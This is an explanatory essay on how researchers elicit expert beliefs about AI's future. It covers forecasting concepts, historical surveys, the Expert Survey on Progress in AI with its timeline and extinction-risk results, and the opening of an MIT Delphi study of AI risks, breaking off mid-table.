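# How researchers draw out experts' beliefs about the future of AI

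## What experts' implicit models are and how they can be drawn out

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for recording what experts believe about an uncertain matter, as statements, probabilities or choices. Governments and researchers use it when someone has to make a decision but measurements are sparse or missing. The future of artificial intelligence (AI) is one such uncertain matter. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, wrote that there was not yet an objective basis for predicting how fast machine intelligence would develop, and that for the time being one could only record samples of opinion. Researchers have continued to collect them. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, knew of 19 surveys on when machines would reach human-level intelligence, the first published in 1972.

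These surveys asked experts for dates. An expert who answers 2045 bases that date on beliefs about what drives AI progress, what could stop it, and what one advance makes possible next. Experts have seldom written these beliefs down, and two experts can give the same date based on quite different beliefs.

### Implicit models, forecasts and rationales

Epstein (2008) argued in *Why Model?* that anyone who projects how something such as an epidemic or a war will unfold is already running a model. The model is usually implicit, meaning that the person has not written it down. Its assumptions are hidden, and nobody has tested whether they are consistent with one another or with the data. Once the person writes the model out, others can change one assumption at a time and see how the result changes.

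An expert's implicit model of AI is the set of causal beliefs that the expert uses to make predictions but has not written down. A forecast, such as "30% by 2040", is the model's output. A rationale is the written reasons a forecaster gives for a number. It is imperfect evidence about the model, because the forecaster may leave out an assumption that seems too obvious to mention, or may choose a number by feel and find reasons afterwards. One way to check a stated reason is to ask the forecaster what the number would be if that reason turned out to be false. If the number would not change, the reason probably did not affect the forecast.

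Epstein also distinguishes explaining from predicting. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes, but geologists can't use it to predict the day of the next one. Similarly, an expert may understand very well why AI improves but be poor at predicting when it will reach a milestone, while someone who only extends a trend line may get the date right.

A small invented case shows why the model matters as well as the forecast. Two experts both put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by a certain date at 30%. AGI has no agreed definition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND that language models drafted and the human authors checked, use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, and that will do here. Both experts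 think that one technical obstacle stands in the way (say, that AI systems cannot keep learning from experience once their training ends) and that AGI will not arrive in time unless it falls. Their arithmetic differs:

- Expert A: 1/3 chance that the obstacle falls × 90% chance of AGI if it does = 30%
- Expert B: 75% chance that the obstacle falls × 40% chance of AGI if it does = 30%

A thinks the obstacle will probably remain, but that little else is in the way. B expects it to be overcome, but sees more trouble after it. If a laboratory credibly announces that the obstacle has been overcome, A moves to 90% and B to 40%, so two forecasts that were identical before the announcement are now 50 points apart. Weaker evidence also moves them by different amounts. If it adds ten points to the chance that the obstacle will be overcome, A's forecast rises by nine points and B's by four. The forecasts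 stay equal only if the obstacle proves permanent, in which case both drop to zero.

The 90% and the 40% are conditional forecasts, probabilities that assume something else happens. Whether the obstacle will be overcome is a crux for both experts, a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger question. What else AGI would need is a crux in a slightly different sense, because settling it would narrow the disagreement that the news created. If B persuaded A on that point alone, before any news, A's forecast would drop from 30% to about 13%. If A persuaded B, B's forecast would rise to about 68%.

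Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because a bare 20% chance of some event does little to help a minister who wants to know whether a given policy would change that chance. They also describe the opposite case to A and B, where people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. Experts can therefore have different models even when they share evidence or give the same number.

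### Dates, probabilities and scores

Researchers can ask about timing by fixing a date and asking for a probability (how likely is AGI by 2040?), or by fixing a probability and asking for a date (by what year would you give it a 10%, a 50%, a 90% chance?). The dates given in answer to the second form are quantiles. The 50% date is the expert's median, the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Both forms pick out points on the same rising curve of probability over time, so a consistent person would give the same curve either way, but in practice people's answers differ. In a 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues gave some respondents fixed years and others fixed probabilities, and those given fixed probabilities gave timelines 57% shorter than the others did. A difference caused by a question's wording or layout is called a framing effect.

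Researchers must also choose how to combine experts' answers. Suppose three people name 2035, 2040 and 2200. The median, or middle answer, is 2040, but the mean is about 2092 because of the one distant date. Outlying dates for AGI nearly always make the mean later, since nobody can name a past year. Zhang and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers and then took the medians of the curves' parameters, which makes the result less sensitive to outliers. But as they acknowledge, a gamma distribution assumes that the probability eventually reaches 100%, so it can't represent the view that AGI may never arrive.

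To check a forecast, someone has to resolve the question, which means settling it by a stated rule once the facts are known. Nobody can resolve "AGI by 2040" until someone has said what counts as AGI and who decides. With a hard deadline, a forecast that most people would call close can also score badly. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a high probability for 7 July when the event happens on the 14th. A full curve, with a probability for every date, avoids much of this problem.

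The usual score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 30%:

- the event happens: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49
- the event does not happen: (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09

Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time. Experts A and B both answered 30%, so they get identical scores on this question whatever happens, but their conditional forecasts can distinguish them. If the obstacle falls and AGI follows in time, A's 90% scores 0.01 and B's 40% scores 0.36. If the obstacle falls but AGI does not follow in time, A scores 0.81 and B scores 0.16. If the obstacle holds, the conditional forecasts cannot be scored, and nobody learns which expert was right about the second step.

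Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 30% chance, about three in ten of them happen. One result, or even five, can't show whether someone is well calibrated. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

### Who counts as an expert

Baret, Révai and colleagues point out in a chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that no single person can know all of AI. The OECD's project on AI and skills had computer scientists judge whether AI could answer questions from tests written for humans. Many questions drew on several subfields, and sometimes only one or two of the experts present knew of the system that could do a given task.

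Surveys most often sample researchers who publish on AI. These researchers know the methods and where those methods fail. But a specialist in computer vision may know little about robotics, and writing papers does not train a person to put probabilities on events thirty years away. University researchers also cannot see what companies have built but not yet released.

Sarma and colleagues think that the leading laboratories are in the best position to track the share of AI research that AI already does, which they regard as the most relevant early sign of very rapid progress. But outsiders cannot easily verify what the laboratories' staff and executives report, and a company has a financial interest in what others believe about its future. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

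Policymakers know which measures a government could pay for and get approved, and how officials behave in an emergency. They mostly depend on the other groups for the technical part of the question.

Superforecasters are skilled generalists selected for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. They have practice in estimating how often events of a given kind happen and in revising their forecasts when news comes in. However, they have to learn the technical material second-hand, and a good record on questions about elections and wars that resolved within a year or so is weak evidence of skill on a question about 2060.

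### The surveys of 1972, 2006 and 2012–13

In 1973, Michie reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. It is unclear whether he ran the poll himself, according to *Michie Survey*, a page by AI Impacts, a research project that collects AI forecasts. Respondents estimated how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at adult human level. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces the answers: nobody chose 5 years, 1 chose 10, 17 chose 20, 19 chose 50, and 25 chose more than 50. The column is headed "Percentage", but the entries add up to 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people. The median answer was therefore 50 years, or 2022, and AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* gives the same median. Because there were only five options, some of those who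 chose 50 may have had 35 in mind. Respondents were also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines. About half of those who replied thought it negligible, and most of the rest thought it substantial.

More elaborate methods appeared almost at once. For *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) asked AI experts when hypothetical products on a list would reach the prototype stage and the market. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own.

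In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference, AI@50, for the fiftieth anniversary of the summer project that gave the field its name. *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Moor, 2006) lists projecting where AI was going as one of the event's three aims, and participants used wireless handsets to vote on questions about AI's future. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results from the organisers. Of 123 votes on the earliest date at which machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, 41% went to "more than 50 years", 41% to "never", and only 7% to the next 25 years. The audience included graduate students as well as the surviving participants of 1956. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, the researcher Luke Muehlhauser suggested that students may have cast many of the votes. He also suspected that some voters took "every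 aspect" to include consciousness.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, philosophers then at Oxford, ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013. They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. (The later Expert Survey on Progress in AI uses the same name for a stricter standard.) They wrote to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, many of them critical of large claims for the field; participants in two conferences on AGI and its risks, mostly technical people committed to building general AI; members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence; and the 100 most cited living authors in AI. The respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI, assuming that science went on without major disruption. The medians were:

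| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median of 2040 depends a good deal on who replied. The AGI group supplied 42% of the answers, and the median in each of the other three groups was 2048 or 2050. The mean of all the 50% dates was 2081, because the form accepted any year up to 5000. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of these averages. At the 90% level, 28 people, about one in six, answered "never", and counting them as very late dates would have either moved the median of 2075 later or left it unchanged.

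Nearly seven in ten of those invited did not reply, which could have caused non-response bias if their views differed from those of the people who did. One refusal suggested that skeptics may have been less likely to answer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and lifelong critic of AI, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then personally emailed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to ask again, and got three more answers, too few to show whether the results were biased. Two came from highly cited authors, who gave earlier dates than their group's average. The third, from the philosophy conference, fell between that group's median and its mean.

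"Never" answers fell from 41% in 2006 to 4% at the 50% level here, but the two surveys had different respondents. This one also used a lower bar, doing most jobs as well as a typical worker rather than simulating every aspect of intelligence, so the drop doesn't show that experts changed their minds.

Müller and Bostrom's survey also gives some evidence of the models behind the dates. Assuming HLMI is achieved, respondents gave a median chance of 10% that machines far better than every human at most professions would follow within two years, and 75% within thirty. The most cited authors put the thirty-year figure at 50% and the AGI group at 90%. Respondents also put an average chance of 31% on HLMI turning out bad or extremely bad for humanity; the two conference groups averaged about 35%, and the Greek researchers and the cited authors about 20%. The form opened by asking respondents to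 pick from a list the research approaches likely to contribute most to HLMI. Cognitive science came first with 48%, ahead of neural networks with 40%. Whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain in software, got 46% in the AGI group, but none of the cited authors picked it. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people picked and the dates they gave. The dates may not have rested on views about methods, or tick boxes may be too crude to show a connection.

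### Numbers, reasons and choices

Researchers can record experts' numbers, reasons or choices, and many studies mix them. Numbers are the easiest to collect. A questionnaire can go to thousands of people, and averaging their answers reduces random error. But respondents who never meet can neither sway nor correct one another, and the average of A and B is still 30%.

Reasons take more time than numbers, both for experts to give and for others to read. Baret and colleagues recommend discussion for complex questions, with a facilitator who keeps the group from overconfidence or groupthink. In their own project, experts first rated AI's abilities in a survey, then discussed the results in a three-hour online meeting, after which the organisers invited them to revise their ratings. During the meetings, experts repeatedly explained how they would now change a rating, but they did not go back to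 the survey to do it. The survey ratings therefore missed these changes, and the project had to rely partly on the discussion to know what its experts thought.

Researchers can observe choices by putting people in a situation and watching what they do. Suppose that A and B play ministers in an exercise and the organisers announce that the obstacle has fallen. A commits the emergency budget that afternoon, while B commissions a study. Their responses clearly differ, though neither has stated a probability. The difference is harder to interpret, because a choice also depends on aims, constraints and appetite for risk. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decisionmakers who accept identical forecasts may act differently. B may think AGI unlikely, or may think it nearly certain but dislike spending money quickly.

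## Surveying thousands of researchers in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of large surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts has run since 2016. AI Impacts invites people based only on whether they have recently published at a leading AI venue, whereas Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups, and their overall date depended heavily on which groups replied. AI Impacts also repeats most of its questions almost word for word so that it can compare answers over time.

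The survey has had four rounds. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the 2016 round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and a 2024 preprint with the same title, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, gives some further details. AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, has reported the main figures from that round.

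### Who gets which questions

In 2016 the organisers contacted researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS (then NIPS) and ICML. In 2023 they added the machine-learning conference ICLR, the broader AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. Researchers need only one paper from the previous year to qualify. Grace and colleagues report that respondents had worked in their area for a median of five years, so many were fairly new to it. The organisers describe them as experts in AI research who may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical forces that affect AI.

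To keep the questionnaire short, the organisers assign many of the questions at random, so nobody answers all of them. In 2023 each person gave dates for four of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment-processing website, so each task received about 250 estimates. The survey received 1,714 usable answers on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 on the full automation of labour (FAOL).

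Random assignment also lets the organisers test their wording. If two random halves of the respondents see different versions of a question and their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording must have caused the difference.

ESPAI sets a much higher bar for HLMI than Müller and Bostrom did. Unaided machines must be able to do every task, not just most professions, better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents leave aside tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They judge whether machines could do the work, even if nobody uses them for it. They also assume that science continues without major disruption, so their HLMI dates are conditional forecasts.

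### Two ways of asking for a date

Half of the respondents get the fixed-probabilities form, on which they estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get the fixed-years form, on which they estimate the chance of HLMI within certain numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Each person keeps the same form throughout the questionnaire.

Suppose that one respondent thinks HLMI as likely as not within 10 years and another within 100. Suppose also that the late respondent's curve is just the early respondent's stretched to ten times the length. If both are consistent, they would give these answers:

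| | Early respondent | Late respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities: 10% | 5 years | 48 years |
| Fixed probabilities: 50% | 10 years | 100 years |
| Fixed probabilities: 90% | 18 years | 182 years |
| Fixed years: within 10 years | 50% | almost 0% |
| Fixed years: within 20 years | 93% | 1% |
| Fixed years: within 50 years | almost 100% | 11% |

On the fixed-years form, the late respondent never gives a 50% date, so the analysts have to estimate it from answers of 0%, 1% and 11% by assuming the shape of the rest of the curve.

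Real respondents are not consistent in this way. In 2023, those given the fixed-years form put a 50% chance on HLMI within 34 years, while those given the fixed-probabilities form put it within 17. The fixed-years form also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, and Zhang and colleagues found an effect in the same direction. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, giving a combined forecast of a 50% chance within 24 years, or by 2047.

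The form of the question changed the date by 17 years, more than the 13 years by which the combined forecast dropped between 2022 and 2023. The drop still looks real, because even the fixed-years form gave 34 years, which was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The drop was also statistically significant among the respondents who had the fixed-probabilities form in both rounds. The survey is better evidence of a shift toward earlier dates in researchers' expectations than of any particular date.

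### From three answers to a headline date

Each person's three answers give three points on their probability curve. To fill in the rest, the analysts fit a gamma distribution, whose curve starts at zero and rises towards 100%. Two numbers determine the curve. The scale stretches it over a longer or shorter time, and the shape controls how gradual the rise is relative to its length. Two numbers usually can't match three answers exactly, so the fitted curve passes close to them.

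Both invented respondents have a gamma curve with a shape of 4. The scale is about 2.7 years for the early one and 27 years for the late one. With this shape, the probability that HLMI has arrived after *t* years is

1 − e^(−s) × (1 + s + s²/2 + s³/6), where s = *t* ÷ scale.

For the early respondent at 20 years, s is about 7.3 and the probability is 93%.

The analysts then average the curves. For each future year they take the mean of all the respondents' probabilities, and the headline date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%. For the two invented respondents the average looks like this:

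| Years ahead | Early respondent | Late respondent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 20 | 93% | 1% | 47% |
| 26 | 99% | 2% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 6% | 53% |
| 100 | 100% | 50% | 75% |

The headline figure would be 26 years, although neither respondent expects HLMI to arrive around then. The early respondent is almost sure that it will have arrived by that point, while the late one is almost sure it won't have.

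The average also rises by only six percentage points between year 20 and year 40, because the early respondent has assigned nearly all their probability by year 20 and the late one has assigned very little even by year 40. Where the curve is this flat, a small change in anyone's answers can move the group's 50% date a long way. For example, if the early respondent keeps the 50% date at 10 years but becomes slightly less certain, answering 3 and 23 years for 10% and 90% instead of 5 and 18, the group's 50% date moves from 26 to 32 years.

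The mix of people matters even more. Take a hundred respondents, all of whom hold one of these two views:

- 55 early, 45 late: 50% after 18 years
- 50 early, 50 late: 50% after 26 years
- 45 early, 55 late: 50% after 46 years

The median of everyone's 50% dates would not help here, because it would be 10 years for the first group and 100 years for the last.

Many of the actual respondents fall between these extremes, so their average is less flat in the middle. But some of the published results look like the same effect. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which HLMI had a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027, while the 50% date moved by 13 years. For the 32 tasks included in both rounds, the 50% dates moved earlier by an average of one year, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Respondents may have changed their minds much more about distant events than about near ones, or modest changes may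 have had a large effect on a flat part of the curve.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that fitting the curves and combining them both involve judgement calls. One is the choice of a gamma curve, which cannot represent the view that HLMI may never arrive.

The margin of error is also easy to misread. The confidence interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, and Grace and colleagues warn that respondents had not moved closer together. Many respondents may not realise how far apart they are. When the organisers asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

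### The four rounds

| Round | Invited | Replies | Response rate | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 50% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | about 4,270 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | about 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Two of these dates appear differently elsewhere, though neither difference matters for the trend. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, gave that year's HLMI forecast as 37 years, or 2059, and Portfolio repeats that date. Grace and colleagues explain that small changes to the code and better data cleaning later moved it to 2060. For 2016, the original paper put FAOL 122 years away, or 2138, while the journal article on the later rounds has 2136.

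Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected HLMI in 45 years, and those surveyed at the end of 2024 expected it in 18. The expected date therefore moved 19 years earlier over those eight years. Most of that shift came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and prominent researchers signed two public letters about the risks of AI. In the previous six years, the expected date had changed by only one year.

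The organisers tripled the number of venues in the same period, which could have changed the result by bringing in people with different views, but Grace and colleagues report that respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to those from NeurIPS and ICML. Each round used a new sample, apart from a small group from 2016 whom Zhang and colleagues contacted again in 2019, so the surveys mostly can't show whether individual researchers changed their minds.

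The December 2024 figures also need some care. AI Impacts removed nearly a quarter of the 2,052 people who replied because it had invited them by mistake, which left 1,580 in the analysis. Presumably some of the people who did not reply were also invited by mistake, so the response rate among those who qualified could be somewhat higher or lower than 10%. The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them.

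### Every task or every occupation

FAOL arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. Respondents again ignore jobs where being human is an advantage, and judge only whether automation is feasible. In every round they have put FAOL more than fifty years after HLMI, though it should come at about the same time or earlier. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it's hard to see which occupation could be left.

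The gap is much smaller at lower probabilities. In 2023, researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037. Their answers about full automation therefore differ by ten years at a 10% chance and by 69 years at a 50% chance.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they list several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents might therefore account for the chance that a war or other disaster holds AI back only when they answer about FAOL. The invented pair of respondents shows how much this could matter. If both see a 30% chance that a disaster stops AI research for good before HLMI arrives, their average reaches 50% only when the original curve reaches about 71%. This moves the 50% date from 26 years away to 91, but the 10% date only from about 6 years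 away to about 7. A modest chance of disaster could thus explain a large gap at 50%, but it would not easily explain why the real 10% dates are 4 and 14 years away.

Another possible explanation is the questions that come before FAOL. Respondents first estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an occupation that they expect to be among the last to be automated, and estimate when that will happen. In 2023 they most often named computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by jobs in the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). They therefore have a particularly difficult case in mind when they reach FAOL, whereas respondents who get the HLMI question are not asked to look for the hardest task.

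Respondents may also read the two questions differently than the organisers intended. The word "occupation" may bring to mind physical work that "task" does not, and some people may estimate when employers will actually have replaced all workers, even though they are told to consider only feasibility. Grace and colleagues think such misreadings are possible, based on their experience testing the questions.

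A study could separate some of these explanations fairly easily, for instance by adding the assumption about disruption to the FAOL question for a random half of respondents. Until then, there is no good reason to treat the HLMI date as what researchers really think and the FAOL date as a mistake. Grace herself called leaving the FAOL answers out of her 2022 headline date a bias.

A different calculation gives some support to the earlier date. The organisers asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their area of AI had come since they started working in it. Extending that rate forward gave a median of 19 more years in 2023, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But this calculation assumes that progress continues at the same speed, and human-level performance in one area is much easier to reach than human-level performance at everything.

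### What respondents think drives progress

Most ESPAI questions ask for dates and probabilities, but a few ask more directly about the beliefs behind them. In 2023 the organisers asked respondents how much slower AI would have advanced over the past decade with only half as much of each of five inputs: researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms.

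Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or algorithmic progress would have reduced it the least. But they thought all five factors mattered a good deal. Grace and colleagues take this as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress. Answers varied widely, and surprisingly many people answered 0% or 100%. Some may have misunderstood the question, since it's hard to believe, for example, that halving funding would have stopped all progress.

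These answers are a small part of the implicit model behind a person's date for HLMI. Predicting that date would also require knowing how quickly the person expects computing to get cheaper and whether they think the same inputs will matter in the future. Two people could therefore agree on everything about the last decade and still give dates fifty years apart.

The organisers also asked about what happens after HLMI. They described an argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median respondent also gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would follow within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance that they would follow within thirty.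 Müller and Bostrom's respondents had answered 10% and 75% to a similar question a decade earlier, and the figures in ESPAI's 2016 round were 10% and 50%. Researchers moved the date of HLMI much earlier, but their view of how quickly it would lead to something more powerful changed only a little.

### The chance of extinction

The best-known ESPAI result is respondents' estimate of the chance that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, the median answer to the general version of this question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In December 2024, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

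The median doubled while the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers like 1, 5 or 10%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. The mean is a better guide to the change in opinion, which was small. The mean is higher than the median in both years because a minority gave very high answers. In 2024, when AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 26% of respondents gave a chance of at least 25%.

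The share of 2023 respondents who put the chance at 10% or more also varied, from 38% to 51%, depending on which version of the question they answered. That year, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence who was among those invited in 2023, argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. Some evidence supports the concern that the question affects how prominent the risk looks. In another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio compares with ESPAI, only 3% named existential risk when asked in an open question what worried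 them most. The two results can both be true, since a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something that is more likely and would happen sooner.

The units of the answer can matter far more than any of these differences. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, tested this on members of the public. People who gave the chance of human extinction as a percentage answered with a few per cent. Others saw the odds of some familiar rare events and then filled in the blank in "1 in ...". Their median answer was about 1 in 15 million, or roughly 0.000007%, a number few people would think to enter as a percentage.

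The odds version made very small answers easy to give, and its examples may have suggested that such answers were appropriate, so it isn't clear that it measured people's beliefs any better. But it does show that many members of the public have no settled number for extinction. AI researchers are more used to numbers and have thought more about AI, so their answers might change less. The published ESPAI rounds asked for percentages, though, so nobody knows how far a median of 5% or 10% would fall if AI Impacts asked for odds.

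### Who replies, and who is missing

The most common objection to ESPAI is its low response rate, which has fallen in every round, from 21% in 2016 to 10% in 2024. If people who worry about AI or expect HLMI soon are more willing to take the survey, the results will overstate how common those views are.

Sampling thousands of researchers reduces random error but not non-response bias, which could be large here. About 15% of those invited in 2023 replied, and between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something as bad. If everyone who didn't reply would have given a lower chance, the true share would be only 6 to 8% of those invited. This extreme case seems unlikely, but the response rate alone can't rule it out.

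AI Impacts has looked for such bias by comparing groups, and Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. This matters because some groups answer differently. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so if they had been much more likely to reply, the headline date would have been too early. But the check works only for traits that the organisers can find out about people who did not reply. Two researchers of the same age, from the same country and with the same number of papers can have very different opinions about AI, and those opinions may determine whether they open the email.

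Other critics complain that many of the published numbers rest on far fewer people than took part. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methodology in 2025 because she thought misunderstandings had led people to underrate it. Most of the missing answers in 2023 were missing because the organisers had assigned those questions to only a random part of the sample. A random 250 respondents have on average the same opinions as the full 2,778, but with more random error. For a yes-or-no question on which people split evenly, the margin of error would be about six percentage points with 250 answers and two with 2,778. People who give up halfway through could bias the results, because they may be the ones who find the questions silly or too hard.

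The sample probably also includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which build the most advanced systems. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts itself thinks so, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which it takes its names. A larger sample from the same venues would not solve this. Researchers at these companies know about unreleased systems, and if that makes them expect faster progress, the ESPAI dates are later than a full sample of the field would give. But they may also have joined those companies because they already expected HLMI soon.

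### The same questions to other people

Groups chosen differently can give very different answers. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, surveyed the people due to attend. Fifty-nine let the organisers publish their answers. Their median 50% date for AGI was 2033, nine years earlier than the HLMI date in the latest ESPAI round. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and their mean was 34%, compared with 10% and 18.3% in ESPAI.

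Some of the difference in dates comes from the definitions, since the summit survey did not require machines to outperform people at every task. The summit answers also came 14 months later, after a year of rapid progress. Neither explains the difference in risk as well. The summit question had a deadline of 2100 and ESPAI's general question had none, which should have made the summit answers lower.

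The choice of respondents is the more likely explanation. People who think AI could end human civilisation are more likely to work on preventing it, and more likely to be invited to a summit about it. They have also thought about the subject longer than most people who publish machine-learning papers, so their answers may be better informed. The survey can't separate these two effects. Even within AI safety, it mostly reached one network of organisations, and people who campaign for a pause in AI development, for example, may have had little influence on the result.

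Non-experts can select themselves in much the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered a question adapted from ESPAI's on extinction. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range and their mean was 50.5%. The question differed slightly from ESPAI's, and the audience picked from ranges instead of typing a number, but they had also chosen to attend an event about whether AI threatens human existence.

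## Anonymous rounds with feedback in the MIT Delphi study of AI risks

ESPAI respondents never see one another's answers, so a person who has misread a question or missed an important fact has no way to find out. The Delphi method lets experts learn from one another without meeting. A typical study goes like this:

1. The organisers choose a panel and send every member the same questions.
2. Each member answers alone, usually with written reasons.
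3. The organisers summarise the answers and reasons and send the summary to everyone, without names.
4. Each member may revise their answers.
5. The organisers repeat steps 3 and 4 until the answers stop changing much, or for a number of rounds that they fixed in advance.

Organisers keep the answers anonymous because people in a meeting may defer to whoever is most senior or most insistent, and may not want to back down in front of colleagues.

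Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s. *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, describes an early use of it. Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts to take the position of a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount. The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After five questionnaires, the highest estimate was about twice the lowest. Dalkey and Helmer also asked the experts which factors they had considered and what further data would help them, so the early method drew out part of each expert's implicit model as well as a number.

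### The panel and the rating scale

In September 2025, the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began a three-round Delphi study of 24 risks from AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, a person needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The organisers invited 826 people directly or on the recommendation of colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. The rest of the 272 came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form.

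Only nine panellists said they worked for a leading AI company. According to the project's results page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes and people who manage AI risk at banks. Most panellists therefore work on AI's risks for a living, whereas ESPAI invites researchers regardless of their interest in risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts.

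The list of risks runs from toxic content and fraud to AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, the expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by late 2030. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including these two:

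| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

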